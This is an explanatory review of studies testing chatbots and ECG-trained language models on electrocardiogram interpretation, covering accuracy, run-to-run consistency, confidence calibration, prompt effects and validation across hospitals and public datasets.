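Accuracy also fell steadily as the tracings got harder. On the 18 ECGs that the experts rated most difficult, ChatGPT-5 answered 60.6% of the questions correctly. It took a median of 4.6 minutes to start its answer, compared with three seconds for Copilot. In one case ChatGPT-5 took 14 minutes to start, longer than the ten minutes that guidelines allow for the whole diagnosis.

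The finding of high miss rates is more secure than the ranking of the models, because they appeared in every model and for most abnormalities. The team calculated that a sample of 70 could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of 22 percentage points or more, but the best and worst models differed by just nine points.

### Uncertainty about which model answered

The study originally included a seventh model, xAI's Grok-4, accessed through Perplexity Pro, a subscription service that offers models from several companies. Perplexity later disclosed a bug that had intermittently sent queries meant for Grok-4 to ChatGPT-4 without the user's knowledge. Nobody could tell which model had produced each answer, so the researchers dropped Grok-4 from the analysis.

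The other six have a milder version of the same problem. Their public websites did not show the exact version in use, so Soubh and colleagues recorded the product name, subscription level, location and date instead. A company can change the model behind a product name at any time, and the published sensitivity may then no longer apply to the model a clinician is using. Researchers learned of the Grok-4 switch only because the provider announced it, and a paramedic using a phone would have no better way to notice such a change.

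### Blocked arteries, checked by angiography

Akar and colleagues had a firmer reference standard than the Göttingen team, because angiography had shown whether each of their 36 patients had a blocked artery. On 5 and 6 February 2026 they gave the ECGs to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the emergency specialists and residents, describing each patient only as at moderate risk of an acute coronary problem. The two models had to give a short summary of the findings, a yes-or-no answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Queen of Hearts, the task-specific network, received only the images.

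The table gives the majority answer from each general-purpose model's five runs and from each group of five doctors. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far the true value could be from the result, given the small sample.

| Reader | Blockages found, of 24 | Sensitivity | Others correctly cleared, of 12 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 95.8% (78.9–99.9) | 8 | 66.7% (34.9–90.1) |
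| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 54.2% (32.8–74.4) | 11 | 91.7% (61.5–99.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 58.3% (36.6–77.9) | 6 | 50.0% (21.1–78.9) |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 66.7% (44.7–84.4) | 11 | 91.7% (61.5–99.8) |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 62.5% (40.6–81.2) | 6 | 50.0% (21.1–78.9) |

Queen of Hearts missed one blockage, while the specialists missed eight, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). It also gave four false alarms, compared with one from the specialists, but 12 patients are too few to tell whether its specificity is lower.

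ChatGPT had a higher balanced accuracy than the residents (73% versus 56%). But if the residents had adopted its answer every time, they would have missed two more blocked arteries while sending five fewer patients for an unnecessary angiogram. That would be a worse outcome overall if a missed blockage is more than 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary angiogram, and most emergency physicians would probably put the ratio far higher.

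ChatGPT may have missed some blockages because its threshold for reporting one was high, rather than because it couldn't tell the ECGs apart. Akar and colleagues turned its answers and confidence into a score for each ECG and calculated the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ECG with a blockage scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.81 for ChatGPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.96 for Queen of Hearts. With a lower threshold, ChatGPT would have found more blockages but also raised more false alarms. Someone would first have to set that threshold on other patients, and a clinician who asks a chatbot for a reading doesn't see one.

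Two features of the design complicate the comparison. First, the researchers asked whether there was "an acute coronary occlusion causing a STEMI", wording they kept from the 2013 study by McCabe and colleagues that supplied the ECGs. The reference standard, however, counted every acute blockage, including those without the classic ST elevation, so a doctor or chatbot that correctly answered "no" about STEMI could be counted as having missed a blockage. This problem did not affect Queen of Hearts, because it was not asked the question and its developers trained it to detect blockages with or without ST elevation. Second, the ECGs have been freely available online with the earlier study, so any of the programs may have been trained on them, which would tend to improve the programs' results but not the doctors'.

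### Missed disease and false alarms

ChatGPT and Gemini differed in both of the studies above, but neither consistently misses disease or consistently overcalls it. Lee and colleagues' study shows how much the balance between these two errors can shift. It used 928 ECG images from a cardiology institute in Multan, Pakistan: 239 from patients with a current heart attack, 172 from patients with an old one, 233 from patients with abnormal heartbeats and 284 from healthy people. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) each rated the likelihood of a current heart attack on a five-level scale from "definitely not" to "definite". The study also tested ECG Buddy, a commercial neural network that returns ten scores for specific conditions.

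| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 76.2% | 66.0% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 6.2% | 29.6% | 0.52 |
| ECG Buddy (STEMI score) | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 0.99 |

Both general-purpose models were less accurate than answering "no heart attack" for every image, which would have been right 74% of the time. Gemini's 97% sensitivity means very little because it chose "definite" for 878 of the 928 images, including images from at least 241 of the 284 healthy people.

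Soubh and colleagues had tested Gemini 2.5 on its public website in the same year, and it reported ischaemic ST changes in only 16 of 70 ECGs. The two studies used different questions, patients and routes of access, so their results do not contradict each other. Anyone describing Gemini 2.5 as a cautious or alarmist reader therefore needs to specify how it was queried.

Lee and colleagues also had an emergency physician and a cardiologist check the explanations behind a sample of answers. Of 40 explanations from GPT-4o, they judged two fully correct, 15 partly correct and 23 completely wrong. The sample contained 20 right answers by design, so at least 18 of those came with an explanation that was at least partly wrong. A family doctor who read the explanation to check a right answer would therefore usually have read something false. Gemini did better, with 12 of 37 explanations fully correct,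 but 20 were completely wrong.

ECG Buddy's figures need more caution than the gap suggests. Its manufacturer, ARPI, is listed among the study's author affiliations. The team also chose the cut-offs for all three programs on the same images it used to score them, which tends to inflate the results. The dataset gives one label per image, with no angiography or blood tests to confirm it. These weaknesses couldn't plausibly account for the whole gap between 0.99 and 0.57, but the 97% sensitivity found in Multan may not hold in another emergency department.

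The same split between caution and alarm appears with children's ECGs, which are harder for non-specialists to read because normal values change with age. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* (Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 and Copilot available in November 2025. The researchers gave each model scanned ECGs from 264 children at a specialist clinic in Konya, Turkey, and asked for a single main diagnosis and whether the finding was clinically significant. Three paediatric cardiologists, each with at least 20 years' experience, set the reference standard using the ECG and the child's records. They judged 144 of the ECGs abnormal, including 22 that were urgent.

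| Model | Sensitivity for any significant abnormality | Specificity | Urgent cases flagged, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 47.9% (39.9–56.0) | 76.7% (68.3–83.3) | 13 |
| Copilot | 58.3% (50.2–66.1) | 51.7% (42.8–60.4) | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 79.9% (72.6–85.6) | 36.7% (28.6–45.6) | 22 |

The study's main measure was the likelihood ratio, the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. ChatGPT's was 2.05 for a positive answer and 0.68 for a negative one. If 10% of children in a clinic have a significant abnormality, a positive answer from ChatGPT raises a child's chance of having one to about 19%, and a negative answer lowers it to 7%. Both changes are too small to alter what a careful doctor would do next.

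Gemini flagged all 22 urgent ECGs, the one result that might appeal to a hospital looking for a screening tool. To do so, it flagged 191 of the 264 children. Because only 22 ECGs were urgent, its true sensitivity could be as low as 85%. The count also depends only on whether the model flagged the ECG. A model that called a dangerous ventricular rhythm "significant" but gave the clinician the wrong name for it would still have scored a success.

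The differences in sensitivity and specificity between Gemini and ChatGPT are convincing, but the study's tests of overall accuracy are not, because they don't match its own totals. ChatGPT classified 161 children correctly and Gemini 159, yet the paired comparison puts Gemini ahead by 94.

### Repeated readings of the same ECG

A chatbot's choice of words usually involves some randomness, so the same image and prompt can produce different diagnoses on different runs. Saraç and colleagues ran each ECG once, as did Soubh and colleagues, so their results include this variation, but they did not measure it.

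Akar and colleagues tested how consistently ChatGPT and Gemini answered when asked repeatedly whether the patient behind an ECG had a blocked coronary artery. They used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two readings. It compares how often two runs on the same ECG agree with how often they would agree if someone shuffled all the answers among the ECGs. ChatGPT's kappa was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.66) and Gemini's was 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39). Given how often each model answered yes, two runs on the same ECG must have contradicted each other roughly a quarter of the time for ChatGPT and more than a third of the time for Gemini.

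Agreement was also modest among the five specialists, with a kappa of 0.40, and was 0.09 among the residents. But these figures compare readings by five different people, not five readings by the same person. Hospital staff know that two doctors may disagree and can ask for a second opinion. A clinician who asks a chatbot once sees a single answer, with no sign that the next run might reverse it. The study's sensitivity and specificity describe the majority answer from five runs, which that clinician doesn't get.

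A model can give the same answer about an ECG every time and still be wrong. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, tested five models on 13 ECGs in March 2026, giving each model each ECG five times in separate conversations. The models chose from fixed answers on six items (rhythm, axis, P wave and PR interval, QRS duration, ST segment and T wave, and QTc) and estimated the heart rate.

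| Model | Average accuracy on six items | Average kappa between runs | Average error in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.61 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.51 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.73 | 19.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.20 | 46.7 |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | 64.9% | 0.03 | 31.7 |
| Always the commonest answer | 75.6% | | |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model but the least accurate. A doctor who asked it about the same ECG twice would usually get the same answer and might take this as confirmation, even when the answer was wrong. ERNIE 5.0 had the highest accuracy but almost no consistency.

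Stelling and colleagues describe ERNIE's pattern as high accuracy with low reliability, but a less generous reading is that its answers depended very little on which ECG it received. Its kappa was near zero, which means that two answers about the same ECG agreed no more often than answers about different ECGs. ERNIE could still reach 65% accuracy because most of the right answers were "normal" and it presumably gave that answer most of the time. Kappa has a known weakness: when nearly all answers are the same, a few different ones can bring it close to zero. This probably explains why ChatGPT-5.3 had a kappa of only 0.13 for rhythm while being right 83% of the time. Including more abnormal ECGs would address this weakness, but the study had only two with an irregular rhythm.

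The models did worst on the items that matter most in an emergency. Their accuracy on the ST segment and T wave ranged from 20.0% to 41.5%, while always answering "normal" would have scored 61.5%. Their accuracy on the QTc ranged from 38.5% to 67.7%, also below the 69.2% baseline for always answering "normal". Only ChatGPT-5.3 (90.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (87.7%) scored above the baseline on any item, and only on QRS duration, where the baseline was 84.6%.

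Even the most accurate heart rate estimates were off by about 15 beats per minute on average, and an error of that size can cause errors elsewhere in a report. If a patient has a QT of 400 ms and a heart rate of 75, Bazett's formula gives a QTc of 447 ms, which is normal for a man. If the rate is misread as 90, the calculated QTc rises to 490 ms, and a prescriber might withhold a drug the patient needs.

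Thirteen ECGs are too few to rank the five models. Stelling and colleagues calculate that, with so few independent cases, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 24 percentage points in either direction. Repeated runs make the consistency estimates for these 13 tracings more precise but add no new patients. The reference standard is also weaker than in the other studies. The researchers set it by reviewing existing clinical readings themselves. They all have clinical experience with ECGs, but their listed affiliations are mostly in nuclear medicine and plastic surgery, and none are in cardiology.

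### Stated confidence

If a model's mistakes came with low confidence, a non-specialist would know when to call someone. Akar and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that patient i has a blockage, and oᵢ is 1 if the patient has one and 0 if not. A "no" with 90% confidence counts as a probability of 10%. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). An answer of 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum if the patient has a blockage but about 0.90 if not, so confident mistakes worsen the score heavily.

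Gemini 3 Pro's majority answers were right for 20 of the 36 ECGs. Its median stated confidence was 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong. Its confidence scored 0.400, where lower is better, and stating 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25.

ChatGPT 5.2 scored 0.230, which Akar and colleagues describe as only marginally better than guessing. Two thirds of the patients had a blockage, and giving every patient a 67% chance of one would have scored slightly better, at 0.222. This comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT did not know that proportion. Its average confidence was 75.1% for right answers and 72.7% for wrong ones. This difference of 2.4 percentage points is statistically significant, but too small to help a clinician decide which answers to check.

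### Samples, prompts and patient context

Several of these samples had a far higher proportion of patients with disease than ordinary practice does, which makes an alarm more likely to be correct. When ChatGPT 5.2 reported a blockage in Akar and colleagues' study, it was right 13 times out of 14. If 2% of the patients in an emergency department had a blocked artery, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because all 36 patients in the study had gone for emergency angiography, and those without a blockage often had ECGs that imitate one. It should be easier to rule out a blockage from healthy people's ECGs. The ward ECGs from Göttingen, by contrast, include no ventricular tachycardia or advanced heart block, so they give no information about two emergencies that a paramedic has to recognise.

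Larger samples would help only if the models were also asked better questions. *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,488 images, each shown with and without the background grid. The models had to answer only "Normal" or "Abnormal". That is enough to test a triage tool, but not to show whether a written report names the right abnormality.

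Fixed questions also kept the models from omitting findings or hedging, as they could in prose, so the high miss rates in Göttingen could well be even higher in unprompted reports. Akar and colleagues asked for a short description of the findings before each yes-or-no answer, but their accuracy figures cover only the yes-or-no answers.

The models also lacked the information that a clinician normally has. Stelling and colleagues cite a study by Zeljković and colleagues in which GPT-4 read 150 ECGs correctly 19% of the time from the image alone and 45% of the time with clinical context. For acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks, accuracy rose from 10% to 70%. This suggests that image-only tests underestimate how often a model would reach the right diagnosis in practice, but it doesn't show that the model reads the tracing any better with context. A model told that a 60-year-old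 man has crushing chest pain can propose a heart attack without using the ECG. It would then be wrong about patients whose history and tracing disagree, for whom the ECG matters most. To find out whether a model is reading the tracing or relying on the history, researchers would have to pair some ECGs with a misleading history.

Each study used one main prompt, and the choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In a study by Engelstein and colleagues, GPT-4o separated normal from abnormal ECGs with 53% accuracy when it received only the image and the question, and with 83% accuracy when the prompt included worked examples. Soubh and colleagues wrote a long prompt because short ones had led general-purpose models to give incomplete answers in a pilot. The long prompt seemed to work less well for PULSE-7B, a smaller open model trained on ECG images paired with text. Its balanced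 accuracy was 64.4% with the long prompt and 69.2% with a one-sentence request for a cardiologist's impression, although the difference could be due to chance. Better prompts might raise all the figures in these studies.

Clinicians write their own prompts, but none of the five main studies let a nurse or family doctor do so, and none used photographs taken in a clinic. Saraç and colleagues scanned their tracings on a flatbed scanner and note that glare, distortion and uneven resolution in phone pictures could change the results. For these two reasons, the published tests probably overstate how well the models would perform in clinical use.

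### Evidence on newer models

In *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real cardiology cases, models scored lower on ECG interpretation than on any other task. Their average ECG score was 17.25 and the best was 20.15, while scores for other heart images ranged from 35 to 52. The top two models on ECGs were only 0.06 points apart, so switching between them would have made almost no difference.

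*Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) compares its own ECG system with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. It prints the models' reports on a patient with atrial fibrillation and a complete right bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex. GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a slow sinus rhythm, with a PR interval of about 160 ms and a QRS duration of about 90 ms. Atrial fibrillation has no P waves, so there was no PR interval to measure. One example chosen to illustrate a competing system cannot establish an error rate, but it does show that the failures in the tables can appear in a complete, orderly report with plausible numbers.

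As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published ECG results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The figures above are for earlier models. They cannot be used to estimate how much models have improved, because no two of the main studies used the same ECGs and questions. For instance, ChatGPT-5's balanced accuracy of 61.8% in Göttingen and ChatGPT 5.2's 73% on the angiography set come from different tasks. The newest models may read ECGs much better than their predecessors, but a clinic that wants to use one has no published sensitivity for it, whether for atrial fibrillation, a long QTc or a blocked artery.

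## Tests of models trained to write ECG reports

ECG-language models start from the same kinds of components as ChatGPT or Gemini, but their developers train them further on ECGs paired with text, sometimes using millions of pairs. Some of their tests are also very large, whereas most studies of chatbots used fewer than a thousand ECGs. A larger test gives more precise results for uncommon findings, but it doesn't correct errors in the stored reports used as the reference.

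### From tracing to sentence

PULSE, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has a typical design. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images*, built it from three parts:

1. The encoder takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch, and then adjusts every vector in light of the others. The vector for a QRS complex can therefore reflect whether a P wave comes before it. To keep fine detail, PULSE also cuts a large image into several squares and encodes each one.
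2. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors into the form that a language model uses for words.
3. The decoder, a language model, receives the converted vectors and the user's request. It writes the report one word or word fragment at a time, estimating a probability for every possible next word.

During training, the model sees a past ECG with its report and has to predict each word of that report. The developers adjust the parameters to reduce a penalty:

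Loss = −Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words, request, image)

A correct word adds 0.11 to the penalty if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. The formula weights all words equally, so giving a low probability to the "no" in "no acute infarction" adds the same penalty as giving that probability to any other correct word.

ECG-GPT is much smaller, with 239 million parameters. It combines the image encoder BEiT with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It does not accept questions. Its reports are terse because the statements it was trained on had a median length of 81 characters, the length of "Atrial fibrillation with rapid ventricular response, left ventricular hypertrophy".

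### Images and raw signals

An encoder can also take the raw signal. A ten-second recording at 500 measurements per second contains 5,000 voltages for each lead. An image works where a clinic has only paper, but it is less precise. ECG-GPT shrinks every image to 384 pixels across. Even if a ten-second tracing filled the whole width, each pixel would cover 26 ms, more than the 20 ms between PR intervals of 200 and 220 ms. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *HeartcareGPT* that image-only models also neglect the timing between leads and the changes from beat to beat.

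Liu and colleagues compared image and signal inputs by training two versions of their model on the same data, one with an image encoder and one with a signal encoder. The image version did better throughout, especially on datasets that were not used in training. However, the image encoder had already been trained on ordinary pictures, while the signal encoder was a small network that started from random values. The image version may have done better because of this earlier training. Extra information in the images can't explain the result, because software had drawn them from the signals.

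Some models use both the ECG signal and an image of the ECG. GEM combines these with text, and *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the multimodal ECG-language models. HeartcareGPT has a separate encoder for each form of ECG, and its training data include 12,170 reports from public hospitals with physicians' diagnoses. A score obtained with both inputs doesn't show how accurate such a model would be from a paper ECG alone.

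### ECG-GPT across seven settings

*Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms* reports the largest of these tests. The team trained ECG-GPT on 2,888,384 ECGs recorded between 2000 and 2022 from 601,616 patients in the Yale New Haven hospital system. The paper describes the statements accompanying these ECGs as expert-verified, but the training set also included abnormal emergency ECGs with unconfirmed reports.

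The team validated the model on about 4.1 million other ECGs from seven settings. One was the Yale system, with 250,589 ECGs from patients not included in training. The others were Mount Sinai in New York, Houston Methodist in Texas, a community hospital in Missouri, a Brazilian telehealth network, UK Biobank and the German collection PTB-XL. Software searched the reports for up to 26 conditions chosen by two cardiologists. The team also measured how similar the generated reports were to the originals, but no clinician graded the generated reports.

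The Yale results varied widely by condition.

| Finding in the Yale test set | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast normal rhythm) | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| Left bundle branch block | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| First-degree AV block | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| Atrial flutter | 86.8% | 38.1% |
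| Acute heart attack | 71.1% | 25.5% |
| Third-degree AV block (no signals reach the ventricles) | 69.3% | 26.0% |

The abstract gives an accuracy of 93% to 99% across the 26 conditions, which does not reflect the weak results at the bottom of the table. For acute heart attack, the accuracy was 98.5%, but always answering "no" would have scored about 99.3%. The published rates imply roughly 1,200 correct reports of a heart attack, 3,500 reports that the cardiologist's statement did not support, and 500 missed cases. Some of the 3,500 may have been real heart attacks, but the team had no angiography results to check them against.

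The paper also reports AUCs of 0.92 for atrial fibrillation and 0.85 for acute heart attack. The evaluation recorded only whether each report mentioned the condition, so these AUCs equal balanced accuracy. They are not comparable to the AUC of 0.96 for Queen of Hearts, which came from graded confidence scores.

### Where ECG-GPT's performance dropped

For Mount Sinai, the team used both images drawn by software and the hospital's own image files. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then positive predictive value.

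| Finding | Yale, drawn | Mount Sinai, drawn | Mount Sinai, own files | Houston, own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 93.5% / 90.9% | 94.0% / 87.6% | 97.3% / 64.5% | 94.4% / 80.9% |
| First-degree AV block | 78.7% / 74.3% | 84.5% / 69.9% | 84.3% / 55.0% | 75.5% / 80.9% |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow normal rhythm) | 86.7% / 90.2% | 73.4% / 94.8% | 82.2% / 89.5% | 58.9% / 97.7% |
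| Extra beats from the atria | 61.6% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 76.3% | 34.7% / 73.8% | 30.8% / 79.8% |
| Extra beats from the ventricles | 84.8% / 79.9% | 82.6% / 74.9% | 80.1% / 69.4% | 89.2% / 13.9% |

The model still detected atrial fibrillation fairly well, with a sensitivity of 84% in Houston and 82% at Mount Sinai. The paper reports identical figures for the two Mount Sinai sets, with a margin of error far too wide for 1.4 million ECGs, so the row for the drawn images is probably a mistake.

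The most striking failure is in the last row, where ECG-GPT reported extra ventricular beats in roughly 13,000 Houston ECGs whose reference did not mention them. The model may have misread the Houston page layout, or Houston's doctors may often leave occasional extra beats out of their reports. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The median similarity between generated and real reports in Houston was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for two randomly chosen reports.

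Reports of acute heart attacks were even less dependable away from Yale, where 25.5% of them matched the reference. The paper's precision-recall figures imply that at most about 6% matched on Mount Sinai's own files, and about 3% in Houston. Rarer heart attacks or different reporting habits may explain part of the drop, but an emergency resident in Houston still could not have relied on the Yale figure.

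The study could detect less of this variation than its total of 4.1 million suggests. Fewer than 2% of the images were hospitals' own files. For the Brazilian, British, German and Missouri ECGs, which made up more than half of the total, the references covered only six rhythm and conduction findings and did not include heart attack. The Missouri hospital supplied only 64 ECGs, in which the model found 12 of the 13 cases of atrial fibrillation and 7 of the 11 cases of left bundle branch block.

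### Doctors and models on the same 827 ECGs

The Brazilian network also supplied 827 ECGs with labels that cardiologists had checked. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* tests its own model, LuminaECG, on this set and prints results for human readers, which allows a direct comparison. The scores are F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and reaches 1 only when both are perfect:

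F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

| Reader | Atrial fibrillation | AV block | Left bundle branch block | Right bundle branch block | Fast sinus rhythm | Slow sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cardiologists | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.93 | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Cardiology resident | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Emergency resident | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
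| ECG-GPT | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| LuminaECG | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Task-specific network from 2020 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

This is the best evidence that a report-writing model can match or beat an emergency resident, at least on some common findings. But the margins are small, and the ECG-GPT figures are consistent with a sample that had only 13 cases of atrial fibrillation. The older neural network, which doesn't write prose, did at least as well as both report-writing models on every finding, but it had the advantage of being trained on ECGs from the same Brazilian network as the test ECGs.

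ECG-GPT's score of 0.24 for slow sinus rhythm in the Brazilian data probably reflects a difference in definitions. The model found every labelled case, but only 14% of its reports of a slow rhythm matched the labels, compared with 97% in UK Biobank. If doctors in Connecticut call a rhythm slow below 60 beats per minute and the Brazilian labels use a lower limit, the model would be marked wrong in Brazil for applying the limit it learned at Yale. Conversely, a model tested at the hospital where it was trained can score higher because it learned that hospital's conventions.

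### PULSE, ECGInstruct and ECGBench

Liu and colleagues trained PULSE on ECGInstruct, a set of about 1.2 million image-and-text examples. Some examples are requests for a full report, and others are questions about rhythm, intervals or wave shape. The team used the language model Llama 3 to write many of the questions and answers from existing reports. They generated the images from stored signals and added wrinkles, rotation, yellowed paper or other flaws to about half. About two thirds of the examples come from MIMIC-IV-ECG, whose text is machine-written.

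ECGBench, the accompanying test, covers nine datasets. Four come from the same sources as the training data, though the test ECGs were kept out of training, and the other five are new to the model. The table compares PULSE with the best 2024 general-purpose commercial model on each task.

| Task | PULSE | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a diagnosis from eight options (Chinese ECGs) | 87.9% | 57.5% (GPT-4o) |
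| Choose a diagnosis from eight options (American ECGs) | 81.4% | 51.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Answer 200 textbook-style questions | 64.0% | 43.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Write a report (500 PTB-XL ECGs) | 65.4 of 100 | 50.2 of 100 (GPT-4o) |
| Hold a conversation about an ECG (50 cases) | 41.5 of 100 | 37.1 of 100 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

PULSE's lead shrinks from 30 points to 4 as the tasks become more open-ended and closer to what a family doctor would ask of it. *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) breaks down an earlier version's report score, which was strong on rhythm but weak on wave shapes and diagnoses. Three clinical experts averaged 84.4% on 30 of the textbook-style questions, well above PULSE's score on the full set.

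GPT-4o graded the reports and conversations. To check its grading, cardiologists scored a sample. They gave PULSE's reports an average of 64.1, compared with GPT-4o's 62.8, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92. This supports the overall ranking, but the score averages marks for rhythm, wave shape and diagnosis, so it does not measure how many reports contained a dangerous error. The share of fully correct reports, which a cardiologist assessed for ECG-LENS, is easier to interpret. Das and colleagues acknowledge that ECG-LENS still occasionally invents findings.

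ECG-GPT scored 47.8 on the same report-writing task, slightly below GPT-4o, even though it was far better than GPT-4o at detecting the conditions in the PTB-XL images. Its short statements contain little about wave shapes, which count for a third of the marks. GPT-4o was also grading its own reports in this comparison.

### Measurements from the signal

LuminaECG, released in August 2026, adds an explicit measurement step. Software locates the waves in the raw signal, then draws the ECG with P waves in green, QRS complexes in red and T waves in blue. A 2-billion-parameter model learned to turn these coloured images into eight-section reports. GPT-4o wrote the training reports from the ECG machine's diagnosis and the software's measurements, without seeing the tracings.

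On 79,981 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, LuminaECG's heart rates were off by an average of 0.43 beats per minute, compared with 6.45 for GPT-5.4. LuminaECG's QTc values were off by 8.9 ms. These errors are small partly because the reference measurements came from the same software that coloured the waves. If the software marks the end of a T wave in the wrong place, the model can copy the mistake and still score perfectly. The paper's examples label the reference report as a physician's, but according to the paper, GPT-4o wrote such reports from machine output. The paper reports no clinician ratings of LuminaECG's text.

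One test used patient survival instead of machine-written references. The team used findings from LuminaECG's reports to predict survival among 1,631 Brazilian patients with Chagas heart disease, 104 of whom died. Age and sex alone correctly ranked pairs of patients by risk 68% of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 76%. The reports therefore contain real information about the heart, but they could still include many false statements, because a prediction can improve even if only some of the findings are right.

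*ECG-LLM Foundation Model for ECG-Based Cardiac Reasoning*, the supplement to ECG-LLM, reports that the model, which works directly from the signal, answered yes-or-no questions much more accurately than it listed diagnoses. When asked whether a named diagnosis was present in a MIMIC-IV-ECG recording, it was right 81% of the time. When asked to list the diagnoses, it gave exactly the right set 19% of the time and found just under half of the individual diagnoses. On PTB-XL, the figures were 80% for yes-or-no questions and 43% for complete lists. A paramedic who asks for an interpretation is asking for the list, so accuracy on yes-or-no questions greatly overstates how complete the answer will be.

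### The same public datasets again and again

Most of these models draw on a few public collections.

| Collection | Origin | ECGs | Reference | Used in training by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | One Boston hospital | About 800,000 | Machine statements | PULSE, LuminaECG, ECG-LLM |
| PTB-XL | Germany | About 21,800 | Diagnostic codes and short expert reports | PULSE, HeartcareGPT, ECG-LLM |
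| CODE | Telehealth in Minas Gerais, Brazil | Over 2.2 million | Six rhythm and conduction labels | PULSE (a subset) |
| Chapman–Shaoxing | China | About 45,000 | Diagnostic codes | None of these models |

Developers usually put each patient's ECGs in either the training set or the test set, not both. This stops a model from recognising a patient, but the two sets still come from the same machines and share the same wording and local conventions. ECGInstruct's four sources are less varied than they seem, since one, ECG-QA, consists of questions about another, PTB-XL. ECG-LLM reused parts of ECGInstruct and ECG-QA, and more than 60% of its 5.8 million training examples came from MIMIC-IV-ECG.

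PTB-XL therefore tests ECG-GPT and LuminaECG on a collection not used in their training, but tests PULSE on new patients from a collection that was. LuminaECG's average F1 on the six findings fell from 0.84 on the 827 Brazilian ECGs to 0.68 on PTB-XL and 0.64 on the Chinese Chapman–Shaoxing collection. Its F1 for atrial fibrillation stayed near 0.90 on both collections, but F1 for first-degree AV block fell from 0.82 to 0.43 on PTB-XL and 0.46 on Chapman–Shaoxing, and F1 for left bundle branch block fell to 0.32 on Chapman–Shaoxing. Differences in labelling could explain some of the decline, but a hospital considering the model would have to check this on its own ECGs.

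PTB-XL's expert reports are a better reference than machine-generated text, but they are often lists of key points or written in several languages. Liu and colleagues had to translate and rewrite them before using them to grade prose reports. Scores on this task therefore depend partly on the rewriting, and experts checked only a subset of the rewritten reports.

### Rare findings, pacemakers and poor recordings

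ECG-GPT was tested on 26 conditions, which did not include a long QTc, ventricular tachycardia or paced rhythms (beats triggered by a pacemaker). Even a test on millions of ECGs would not reveal errors in findings that were left out of the scoring. The team acknowledges that it could not evaluate every diagnosis the model might write, but suggests that its results carry over to other conditions. The Yale figures give little support for this, because the rarest dangerous conditions had some of the worst results. The model's results on an untested condition of this kind are more likely to resemble those for third-degree AV block than those for right bundle branch block.

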